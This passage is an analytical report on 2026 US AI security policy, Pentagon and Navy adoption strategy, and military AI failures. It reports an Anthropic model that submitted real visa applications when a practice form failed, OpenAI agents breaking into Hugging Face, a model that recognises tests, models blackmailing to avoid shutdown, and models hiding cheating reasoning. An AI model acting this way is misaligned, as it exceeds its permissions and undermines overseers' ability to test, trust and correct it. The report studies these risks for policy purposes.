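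Klare reads the memorandum as a step towards caution. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Washington civil-liberties group EPIC, takes nearly the opposite view and dismisses the promises on rights as "lip service". Each has a point. Trump asked for more proof than he had in 2025 that military AI works and stays under government control. But he dropped Biden's objective of building international rules, and his memorandum omits the phrase "human rights", which Biden's officials used repeatedly.

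### The Super Intelligence Force

Under Trump's order on vocabulary, "super intelligence" in official American usage now means any AI, which is confusing because researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 without any change to its existing programmes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

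On 4 October, shortly after several technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force. He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former financial regulator, to lead it. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Trump wanted the group to keep America ahead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump also promised the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure.

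The Force's first case involved an Anthropic model and had little to do with any foreign rival. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic had been testing the model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had stayed secure. Anthropic reported the episode itself. The Force responded by telling developers to disclose such incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm.

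At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter that started a 120-day review of how the government should handle AI, which should end in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members also asked the President's science advisers for a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, will design a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other incidents. The Force's leaders had told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but at the meeting the members did not discuss any new law or rule to enforce this.

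The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, which are systems that can take actions on their own. The practices cover technical controls, monitoring, shutting an agent down, keeping the evidence and notifying the government. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight by taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. Mitre and Beall had warned Congress in 2025 that an AI system could itself be the threat. American security agencies now have a working definition of that threat, though they wrote it for much smaller incidents than Beall feared.

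Clayton went further on 17 October, saying that Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reported that the Force was considering mandatory reporting. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate AI cases and be the department's main contact with the Force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the department's task force will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The administration has not yet said how it would reconcile that aim with mandatory reporting.

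### What practitioners believe

Securitisation needs an audience, and the officials and officers who carry out these policies are an important one. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people with experience of national security. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report that 87% had served in the US government, and that the median respondent had ten years' government experience. The survey had more than 70 questions, including these:

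| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What are the top threats from advanced AI? | Adversaries' misuse 72%; automated disinformation 51%; security flaws in AI systems 39%; humans gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| When will AGI-like systems arrive? | By 2032: 63%; by 2035: 80% |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
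| How likely is a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050? | One respondent in four said at least 10% |
| How does the risk of catastrophe compare with the level you would accept? | At or above it: 61% of those who answered both questions |
| Will AI make escalation between the United States and China more likely? | Yes: 54% |
| Could operators detect, stop and correct an agent that exceeded its limits? | Depends entirely on implementation: 48%; difficult or impossible: 26% |

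More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the survey can't show what the wider national security workforce thinks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write in the foreword that they chose the sample size to avoid too much bias in either direction. But a thousand people recruited in the same way could be just as biased. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the project, has campaigned for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Respondents had hardly any common view on loss of control, since the middle half of their answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

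The survey closed six days before OpenAI published its account of how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so respondents' worry about control was not a reaction to that account.

Those consulted ranked adversaries first, which could support the case for racing China. But Shanahan and Reiner report that participants would not prioritize developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, and that they leaned towards caution when asked to balance speed and safety. Participants thought the government's main weaknesses in defending against AI were slow responses, outdated legal frameworks and poor coordination. If others in the security establishment share these views, the establishment accepts the threat but has doubts about racing to develop AGI in response.

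### Britain and Canada

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Its staff kept testing frontier models and studying whether people could lose control of them, so the work changed less than one might expect from the new name. Four months later the Trump administration also dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

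Canadian officials considered a wider range of outcomes. In March 2025, about 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a workshop hosted by the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five scenarios for 2030. AI might stall, or it might advance without reaching AGI. If superintelligent systems exist, two or more actors might control them, only one might, or nobody might be able to. The dangers grow from criminal misuse if AI stalls to war between AI powers, global tyranny and finally a threat to humanity's existence.

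Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years. Some participants also proposed that no one should develop either until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. None of the American policies goes nearly that far. Canada is unlikely to build the first superintelligence, which may make such a ban easier for Canadians to support than for Americans who think their country could build it first. The proposal is not Canadian policy, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that participants and their organisations do not necessarily share all the report's views.

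### Has the security framing helped?

The Trump administration came in hostile to regulation and had promised to leave AI companies alone. Calling AI a security matter gave it a reason to examine them, and it accepted model reviews and incident reports once the concern was hackers and runaway agents. Mythos and the incidents of summer 2026 explain much of this change, because they would have worried any government. The security framing probably had more influence on who took charge than on whether the government acted. The NSA, the intelligence director and the Pentagon now do work that Congress might have given to a civilian regulator.

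Those agencies are used to secrecy. According to Fortune (2026), the White House met Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in August 2026 to review its framework for vetting frontier models, which it had no plans to publish. Only a select group of companies would know the details. Keeping some tests secret makes sense, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. But unless the government publishes at least an outline, outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests are or what happens when a model fails.

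Harms that involve no enemy have also received less attention. Biden's officials wanted model testing to consider privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate, while the study the Force commissioned covers cyberattacks, biological risks and control. Trump opposed much of the earlier agenda for other reasons, so the security framing doesn't fully explain the change. Still, a Labour government in Britain made a similar cut when it renamed its institute.

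Defenders of the framing reply that America's rivals give it little choice. In his June memorandum, Trump accused competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" and promised that America would move faster while keeping its own oversight. Clayton says companies can keep the government informed without the government "holding people back". A contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, also rejected the idea that the only options are rapid deployment with few guardrails and no deployment at all. Security officials do not always want to move fastest. The Daily Beast, citing Politico, described Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Michael as more cautious about deregulation than David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, because they feared sloppy work would give rivals an opening.

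The argument for staying ahead of rival states is strongest for weapons and hacking, where an enemy with better tools can hurt Americans directly. It is much weaker for loss of control over AI. An American lead did not prevent Anthropic's model from filing visa applications, and such incidents will probably become more common if companies cut testing short to protect that lead.

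## How do the Pentagon and the Navy now weigh speed against safety?

Two documents from 2026 set how quickly the US Navy adopts AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January. Hung Cao, the acting Secretary of the Navy, later signed the Navy and Marine Corps' "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence", which the Navy announced on 14 July. Both state that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", a phrase Hegseth used without defining.

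### Hegseth's orders

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, sent Hegseth's strategy to its leaders and commanders in a six-page memo. In it, Hegseth described military AI as a race in which the United States had to protect its lead, and told every part of the department to become "AI-first".

He began with seven "pace-setting projects". Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting, Agent Network develops AI agents to help manage battles, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant deals with deterrence. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents automates office work. Each project has a single leader, who had six months to get a first version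 to users.

Hegseth also wanted troops to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Offices that refuse to give the Pentagon's AI office their data have seven days to justify the refusal. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement not in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification as well as contracting and hiring. In a January speech he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

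The limit on the board's power provides only partial protection. Many of the Pentagon's safeguards are policies, including its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, so the board could in principle waive parts of them.

Hegseth ordered officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it, how it affects missions and how "objective" the models are. He did not ask them to count failures, though a good measure of mission effects might pick some up. He also wrote that usage and mission effects would largely decide which projects keep their money, so a manager gains more from signing up new users than from spending a month looking for faults. Few people were in a position to correct this, since the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

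Hegseth has continued to push for speed. On 30 September he announced a new command for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer because the Pentagon's purchasing system was not keeping up with the technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The Fighting Instructions

Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, published a strategy for the Navy, the Fighting Instructions, a month after Hegseth's memo. AI is a small part of the strategy. Caudle wrote that "treating AI and advanced manufacturing as experimental rather than foundational" had slowed their adoption, according to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026). He told the Navy to agree on data standards across the fleet, build AI into training and maintenance, and make sure commanders can rely on it during operations. He thought the Navy's older AI strategy was still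 sound but a "tad dated", and said he was "not satisfied with where we are".

Most of the Fighting Instructions concern how the Navy gets ships ready. A carrier group normally follows a three-year schedule of maintenance, training and deployment, which Caudle considers too slow. In CSIS's *U.S. Navy Fighting Instructions with the Chief of Naval Operations* (2026), the transcript of a public interview, he said he wants 80 ships ready to fight at short notice, in addition to the hundred or so already deployed. Each of the 80 would have passed a test showing that it can shoot, defend itself, communicate and manoeuvre well enough, but would not have completed the full training.

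Caudle is therefore willing to accept ships that are not fully prepared, as long as they meet a minimum standard, but Hegseth's memo has no equivalent minimum for AI.

### From raw data to an effect in battle

In August 2025 Stuart Wagner, then the chief data and AI officer for the Department of the Navy, warned that aircraft and warships were collecting masses of sensor data that nobody could use in time. That concern was the starting point for the naval strategy, which, according to Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025), he expected to publish that autumn. It came out the following July, after an acting successor had replaced him.

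The seven-page strategy centres on the "Bits2Effects Cycle", which has five stages. *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes them in general terms. In an invented example, a destroyer meets a new kind of attack drone, and the ship's software mistakes it for a bird.

1. **Collection.** The ship automatically records what its radar and cameras detected, instead of discarding the data.
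2. **Transport.** It sends the recording to a place with enough computing power to process it, even if an enemy is jamming communications.
3. **Classification and access.** Software marks how secret the recording is and who may see it, so that engineers can open it without a long wait.
4. **Development.** The engineers use the recording to train a new version of the software.
5. **Testing and use.** They test this version and send it to the fleet, whose next encounters with the drone provide new data.

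MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI* explains that each stage depends on the one before, so the Navy can use the cycle to look for bottlenecks. If engineers can retrain the software in a day but the security review of the recording takes three weeks, hiring more engineers won't shorten that delay.

The Navy will judge itself mainly by its "mean time to effect", the average time from capturing data to producing a result in battle. An average can hide long delays. If nine updates take two days each and a tenth takes 82, the mean is ten days. The measure also doesn't account for quality, so a bad update that arrives in two days improves the average more than a good one that arrives in four.

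### Thirty learning cycles against six

The strategy is based on the idea that, over a long war, "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy", as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*. In *Adapting to Win*, a Hudson Institute report, Clark and Patt likewise call adaptation "the new source of military advantage".

Speed is appealing because it allows more learning cycles. Over a 90-day conflict, a force that adapts in 3 days completes 30 cycles, while one that needs 15 days completes 6. If every cycle brings the same improvement, the faster force improves five times as much.

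But some updates will be faulty. Suppose each good update is worth 1 point and each faulty one costs 4, because crews lose an ability they were counting on. If *N* is the number of cycles and *p* the share of updates that are faulty, the force's total is *N* × [(1 − *p*) − 4*p*]. Suppose also that the slower force uses its extra days for testing and catches every fault, so that it finishes with 6 points. The result for the faster force depends heavily on its error rate:

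| Share of the faster force's updates that are faulty | Faster force's total | Slower force's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 6 |
| 10% | 15 | 6 |
| 16% | 6 | 6 |
| 20% | 0 | 6 |
| 30% | −15 | 6 |

The faster force loses its whole advantage once about one update in six is faulty. The 4-point penalty is invented, and a smaller one would favour speed. A fast force can also repair its mistakes sooner, in 3 days instead of 15, as long as someone notices them and they haven't already done irreversible damage, such as sinking a ship.

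Another problem with counting cycles this way is that a force can work on several updates at once. If the slower force starts a new 15-day update every 3 days, it completes 26 in the same 90 days, compared with the faster force's 30. Each of its updates relies on older data, which is a weakness against an enemy who keeps changing tactics. The Navy therefore also needs to know how many updates it can work on at once, which its mean time to effect does not measure.

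Caudle gave an example of the Navy learning quickly without treating testing as an obstacle. Its ships had been firing SM-6 missiles at drones that cost about $5,000. The surface fleet tried out cheaper interceptors, fired practice shots, worked out tactics, trained a crew and sent the new weapons to sea. The example did not involve AI, but it is the sort of adaptation Cao wants.

### The AI War Council and the December deadlines

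The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) lists six goals Cao set for the department: to put AI into operations sooner, prepare its data better, improve its computing infrastructure, simplify governance, train a skilled workforce, and work more closely with companies, universities and allies.

Many of the tasks under these goals fall due in the first quarter of the 2027 fiscal year, which ends on 31 December 2026. In mid-November, with about six weeks left, there was little public evidence of what the Navy had finished:

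| Due by | Task | Public evidence in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Establish an AI War Council | No clear sign that it exists |
| December 2026 | Begin putting generative AI on ships | Trials were under way before the strategy appeared |
| December 2026 | Bring in at least five AI capabilities and supporting technologies | No clear confirmation |
| December 2026 | Hold at least one hackathon a quarter | One planned for June, before the strategy appeared |
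| December 2026 | Turn the Navy's AI inventory into its authoritative register | An inventory exists, but its new status is unclear |
| December 2026 | Plan better data catalogues; test a service that manages connections between programs | No clear confirmation |
| December 2026 | Plan staff training and new posts; start reporting on priority Bits2Effects cycles | No clear confirmation |
| March 2027 | Automate security classification; connect sensors and operational systems | Not yet due |
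| September 2027 | Merge duplicate data services | Not yet due |
| September 2029 | Double the number of qualified data and AI specialists | Not yet due |

The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, helped run the four-day June hackathon in San Diego. Several of the other tasks are internal paperwork that the Navy might complete without announcing it, so the gaps in the table don't show that the Navy has fallen behind.

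The council matters most for safety because it would decide in peacetime which rules commanders may relax once a war begins. Cao wants it to choose priorities, allocate resources and "pre-authorize wartime modifications to data sharing, classification, and AI deployment authorities", according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy*. The council might, for instance, let ships in combat install an update after a shorter approval process.

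Deciding in advance gives officials time to consult lawyers and engineers, whereas officials in the middle of a battle may drop the rule altogether. However, the council would be approving exceptions for systems that may not exist yet, in circumstances it can only guess at. Cao's wording also leaves open who decides when "wartime" has begun. That would have been a difficult question in 2026, when the Navy was shooting down Iranian missiles and Hegseth was telling his staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Exceptions that expire unless renewed would reduce these risks.

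### What "imperfect alignment" might mean

In a January memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without offering evidence. The Navy took this judgement from the Pentagon, and Cao's strategy repeats Hegseth's words in a passage about adopting a "wartime footing".

The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes "alignment" in the technical sense, as whether an AI system does what people intend. But officials often use the word for agreement between offices and plans, as Hegseth does earlier in the memo when he calls his orders "aligned with America's AI Action Plan". His sentence about alignment follows one about adoption rates, so he may only have meant that the armed forces shouldn't wait for every office to agree. That would be much less alarming, but whichever he meant, he names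 testing as a blocker further down the same page.

If he did mean the alignment of AI systems, he was comparing the risk of flaws with the risk of delay, and both vary too much from task to task for a single ranking to cover them all. A flaw in a program that summarises meetings does little harm, and neither does a delay in getting it. For software that helps a ship defend itself against missiles, either could kill the crew.

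A more useful approach is to compare the harm that another week of testing would prevent with the harm that the delay would cause. Suppose a week of tests has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do 50 points of harm. The week then prevents 5 points of harm on average. If an enemy is exploiting the old software and each week of delay does 8 points of harm, the Navy should install the update now. If the ship is in port and a week's delay does 1 point of harm, it should test first. Treating every decision as if the country were at war would mean using the 8-point figure even for the ship in port, and so skipping a test that was worth the wait.

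Hegseth could reply that nobody knows when a war will start, and that a navy can't acquire reliable AI on the first day of one. This is a good reason to begin work early and practise with AI in exercises, but a weaker reason to skip tests, because a navy that starts early has more time for them.

The two risks also fall on different people. Sailors may die because their tools are outdated or because their tools are wrong. Civilians near a target and allied crews are also exposed to the mistakes, but they have less to gain from American speed and no say in the decision. Cao's plan to "push risk determinations to the lowest level" adds to this problem. A ship's captain understands her needs better than an office in Washington does, but a flawed program on her network may cause problems on other ships whose captains never accepted the risk.

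### What naval technologists think

Some of the Navy's specialists agree with Hegseth that delay is dangerous. Tomer Atzili, who leads work on frontier AI in the office of the department's chief information officer, told a conference in February that the military had long worried about the "risk of action" and too little about the "risk of inaction". He warned that adversaries would "lap" a military that did nothing or moved slowly, according to MeriTalk (2026). Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, welcomed Cao's strategy as "permission to sprint". He wants the Navy to stop counting AI projects and instead compare each tool's time, cost and results with those of the method it replaces, so that it can drop the tools that fail. Annett and Giordano (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research,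 has argued that the department used too little AI in the past.

Caudle told CSIS that a warship takes at least 15 years from first sketch to delivery, and sometimes 25, during which "the world changed underneath us". Asked about accepting technical risks in new ships, he replied that "perfect can't be the enemy of good enough". Software is one of the few things the Navy can still change after it has built a ship, so a slow approval process wastes that advantage.

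Other speakers at the February conference worried about what happens after approval. Daniel Corbin, a technical director in the Marine Corps, has to consider how a new AI system could endanger the whole network it joins. His team was still certifying AI as it would ordinary software, despite concerns that an enemy could manipulate a model once it was in use. Gaurang Dave, of Marine Corps Systems Command, pointed out that many AI products arrive as a black box and keep changing, so approval is "not a finish line". His point is in tension with Hegseth's 30-day rule, since every new model could reopen questions that the last tests had settled. Atzili himself wanted continuous tests for misalignment and corrupted data, which suggests he sees no contradiction between testing and haste.

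Navy officials worried as much about the people using AI as about the software. Randall Sharo, the chief technology officer of Fleet Cyber Command, expected some staff to "cede responsibility to the model" and others to refuse to use it. Larry Lewis had warned the Navy about both problems in his 2019 plan. Robert Keisler, who directs data science and AI at a naval research centre in the Atlantic region, complained that "we do AI for AI's sake" and wanted teams to define success before anyone approves a project.

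Babick's *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* takes the position of an executive officer, a ship's second-in-command. The officer needs to know whether the AI will work when the satellite link fails, and whether the crew will trust it enough to use it while still thinking for themselves. A crew that relies on AI may also struggle if it loses the system during a fight. Babick wants onboard AI to be "bounded, transparent, and resilient", qualities that mean time to effect does not measure.

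Commander Collin Fox, chief strategy officer of the surface fleet's Task Force Hopper, sees the main difficulties as organisational. In *GenAI at Sea for Naval Surface Forces* (Fox, 2026), a talk on the Navy's trials, he argued for putting skilled people and resources as close as possible to the sailors who need them, as Ukraine has done. If he is right, a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board will often not speed up adoption, because the ship will still lack someone aboard who can fix the tool.

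### What the Navy uses and tests

Fox described three trials. One tests an assistant that looks up technical documents to help sailors maintain the SPY radar, and it runs on local computers instead of in a distant data centre. The second collects data on crewed warships to train the software of uncrewed vessels, and the third teaches sailors new skills. According to FedTech, the Navy was also testing AI in February to forecast maintenance, support decisions and track activity at sea, but had not fully built AI into its training cycles or its records of equipment condition.

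The Navy's plans for its Maritime Operations Centers, the headquarters from which fleet commanders direct their forces, are more ambitious. Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza wants AI there to predict what an enemy will do and recommend a response. Taylor (2026), in *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*, makes clear that this is a plan, and there is no public evidence yet that the predictions are any good. CIMSEC's *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center* argues for the idea but lists bias, misread context and misinterpretation as continuing weaknesses.

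The best figures come from mine-hunting. Underwater drones use software to recognise mines, and the Navy used to update it only when a drone came in for maintenance. Project AMMO, which began in 2022, separated software updates from maintenance. The software company Domino claims in *Mean time to effect* (2026) that retraining a model now takes 6 days instead of 12 months, and that installing it takes 6 days instead of 6 months. Domino has a follow-on contract worth up to $99.7 million, which gives it a reason to present the project well, and it does not report what share of mines the retrained models miss. Faster retraining also removes only one of the delays in finding and destroying mines, work that Caudle noted takes a long time and leaves the ships doing it vulnerable to attack.

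The Decoder repeats a claim from Business Insider that a naval AI program cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, but does not say whether the plans were as good as before. More modest uses are easier to believe. At a two-day event described by NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, one team built an AI agent to speed up contract paperwork, where a person can check the result before it matters.

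GenAI.mil has spread fastest. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini model for sensitive but unclassified work, and officials planned to add other models and classified versions, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The Decoder, again citing Business Insider, puts its daily users at 80,000 at launch and 1.5 million in June 2026, which would be half of everyone in the department. Hegseth asked for this kind of number, but it doesn't measure whether users catch the AI's mistakes.

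## What goes wrong when armed forces adopt AI faster than they can test it?

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, American officers prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after reading a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had written the report with the help of a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

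### From a question to a boarding party

The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. Using public information and secret intercepted signals, the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it, and stopped the operation.

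The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first, because people know to be wary of an answer in a chat window, but the same answer formatted as an intelligence report looks like the work of someone who has weighed the sources. The accounts also differ on how much the analyst contributed. In Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, the chatbot combined the public and secret material, while in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed it the mixture. If the tool was commercial, giving it secret intercepts would also have been a serious security breach.

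All of this rests on people CNN did not name, and some claims have more support than others:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four people |
| Armed troops were preparing to board | Two people |
| The report "almost started a war" | One person |
| AI has produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence agencies | One person |
| Younger analysts are more likely to trust AI without checking | Several people |
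| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Which chatbot the analyst used | CNN could not find out |

Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered CNN's questions. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* also reports asking the Pentagon for comment but includes no response. The outline of the story is fairly well supported, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

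The claim about a war is the weakest part. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. Intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots. In 2026 the ship was also Chinese, but the region was already at war and the Americans were planning to board by force, so an exchange of fire was a real possibility.

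Officials told CNN that parts of the government use different AI tools under different rules, with no single standard for checking their output. Some added that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to work faster. In this case, somebody did check, just in time. Nobody outside the government knows how many such reports officials have caught or missed.

### Iran Air Flight 655

In the Navy's worst experience of this kind, the computer was right. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

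The ship had the Navy's most advanced combat system, Aegis, which tracked aircraft by radar. Its recordings later showed that the airliner had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification signal. But the crew told the captain that the plane was descending towards them and speeding up, like an attacking fighter. One operator also reported a military signal. Navy investigators concluded that he had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

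The displays made the crew's job harder. The large screens in front of the captain showed where an aircraft was but not its altitude. To find out whether it was climbing, someone in the middle of a gun battle had to read its altitude off a smaller screen, wait, read it again and compare the two. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number during the flight. Later researchers suggested that some of the crew went on using the old number, which by then belonged to a distant American aircraft that was descending.

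The investigators blamed stress and the unconscious distortion of data. Once someone on the *Vincennes* had called the aircraft a fighter, others interpreted what they saw to fit that description. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because fourteen months earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors after the *Stark*'s crew failed to defend the ship in time.

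People on the *Vincennes* misread correct information from a computer, while in 2026 they believed information that was wrong, so a rule to trust the computer more, or less, would have prevented only one of the two errors. In both cases, people had a plausible story about an enemy and information in a form that was hard to question. The main difference was time. Planning an interception at sea takes long enough that somebody could reread the report, but the captain of the *Vincennes* had minutes. Much of the appeal of military AI is that it shortens the time between detecting something and acting on it.

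### Checking 5,000 targets a day

The Pentagon insists that commanders make the final decision to strike, but their ability to decide properly depends partly on how many decisions they face. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting software, could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. She believes the ability to cross-check targets is eroding.

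Suppose, for illustration, that checking a target takes ten minutes. An officer working a twelve-hour shift can check 72, so 1,000 targets need 14 officers and 5,000 need about 70. If the headquarters still has only 14 officers for 5,000 targets, each target gets two minutes. Most of the targets Maven processes in a day are never attacked. American forces struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days of the Iran war, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), or about 340 a day. Carnegie also notes that Maven has relied mostly on computer vision, an older and narrower technology, and added frontier models only recently. The war is therefore not a clean test of how those models affect targeting.

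People may also check less carefully when the answer comes from a language model. Defense One (2026) described research from the Wharton business school in which users spent less and less time examining a model's answers, and relied even on answers they knew were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Intelligence analysts have more training than most users, but CNN's sources described the same habit among younger analysts.

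The Pentagon's rules offer little help here. Its directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. The analyst's chatbot was therefore unregulated. Officials have tended to assume that such software is safe because a human makes the decision.

### Passing a test for the wrong reason

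More testing has worked fairly well as a remedy for ordinary software, where engineers can trace a fault by reading the program. They did so after a timing error in a Patriot battery in 1991 let an Iraqi missile through to Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, where it killed 28 American soldiers. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from CNAS, the think tank that published Richard Danzig's warning, argues that engineers cannot trace faults this way in neural networks, because their behaviour comes from as many as trillions of numbers set during training.

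The paper only reviews other people's experiments. It mainly argues that a misaligned system differs from one that is merely unreliable. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to go right. It passed every test until the researchers moved the coin, and then it still ran to the right-hand edge.

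Suppose the Navy trains software to spot hostile boats, and in every exercise the boats playing the enemy have their radio transponders switched off. The software may learn that any boat without a working transponder is hostile. It would then do very well in the next exercise but mistake a fishing boat with a broken transponder for an enemy. With a better camera, it would find more of these fishing boats and make the same mistake more often, which is why CNAS warns that improving a misaligned system can make it more dangerous.

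Good test results are also weaker evidence for the most capable models, because these models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. On some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the model before it. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. A model that passes its tests may therefore behave differently once a ship relies on it.

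CNAS is cautious about the more dramatic findings, such as a 2025 experiment in which leading models often blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, and models had so far behaved worse in experiments than in ordinary use. CNAS made that comparison in March, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. CNAS also argues that misalignment may be more likely in war, because enemies deliberately create situations that a model has never encountered. This is plausible, but CNAS acknowledges that researchers have barely studied whether military settings make models behave worse.

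A model often writes out its reasoning before it answers, and sometimes the reasoning reveals an intention to cheat. If the Pentagon rejected every such model, as officials would naturally do, companies would have a motive to train their models to hide this reasoning. CNAS wants agencies to assume instead that a model is working against them, and to have a team play the model's part to see whether the safeguards would stop it. Such exercises would be hard to finish within Hegseth's 30-day limit. CNAS also recommends buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's mistake does not affect every system.

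The paper also helps explain what Hegseth may have meant by "imperfect alignment". The Pentagon's AI office defines alignment in its lexicon as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. If Hegseth's staff had that definition in mind, he was accepting flaws in the models themselves.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues also tested how five language models handle a crisis by having them run imaginary countries. All five escalated at first, and there were rare nuclear strikes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a study of twelve newer models that found similar results. Those models are now well out of date.

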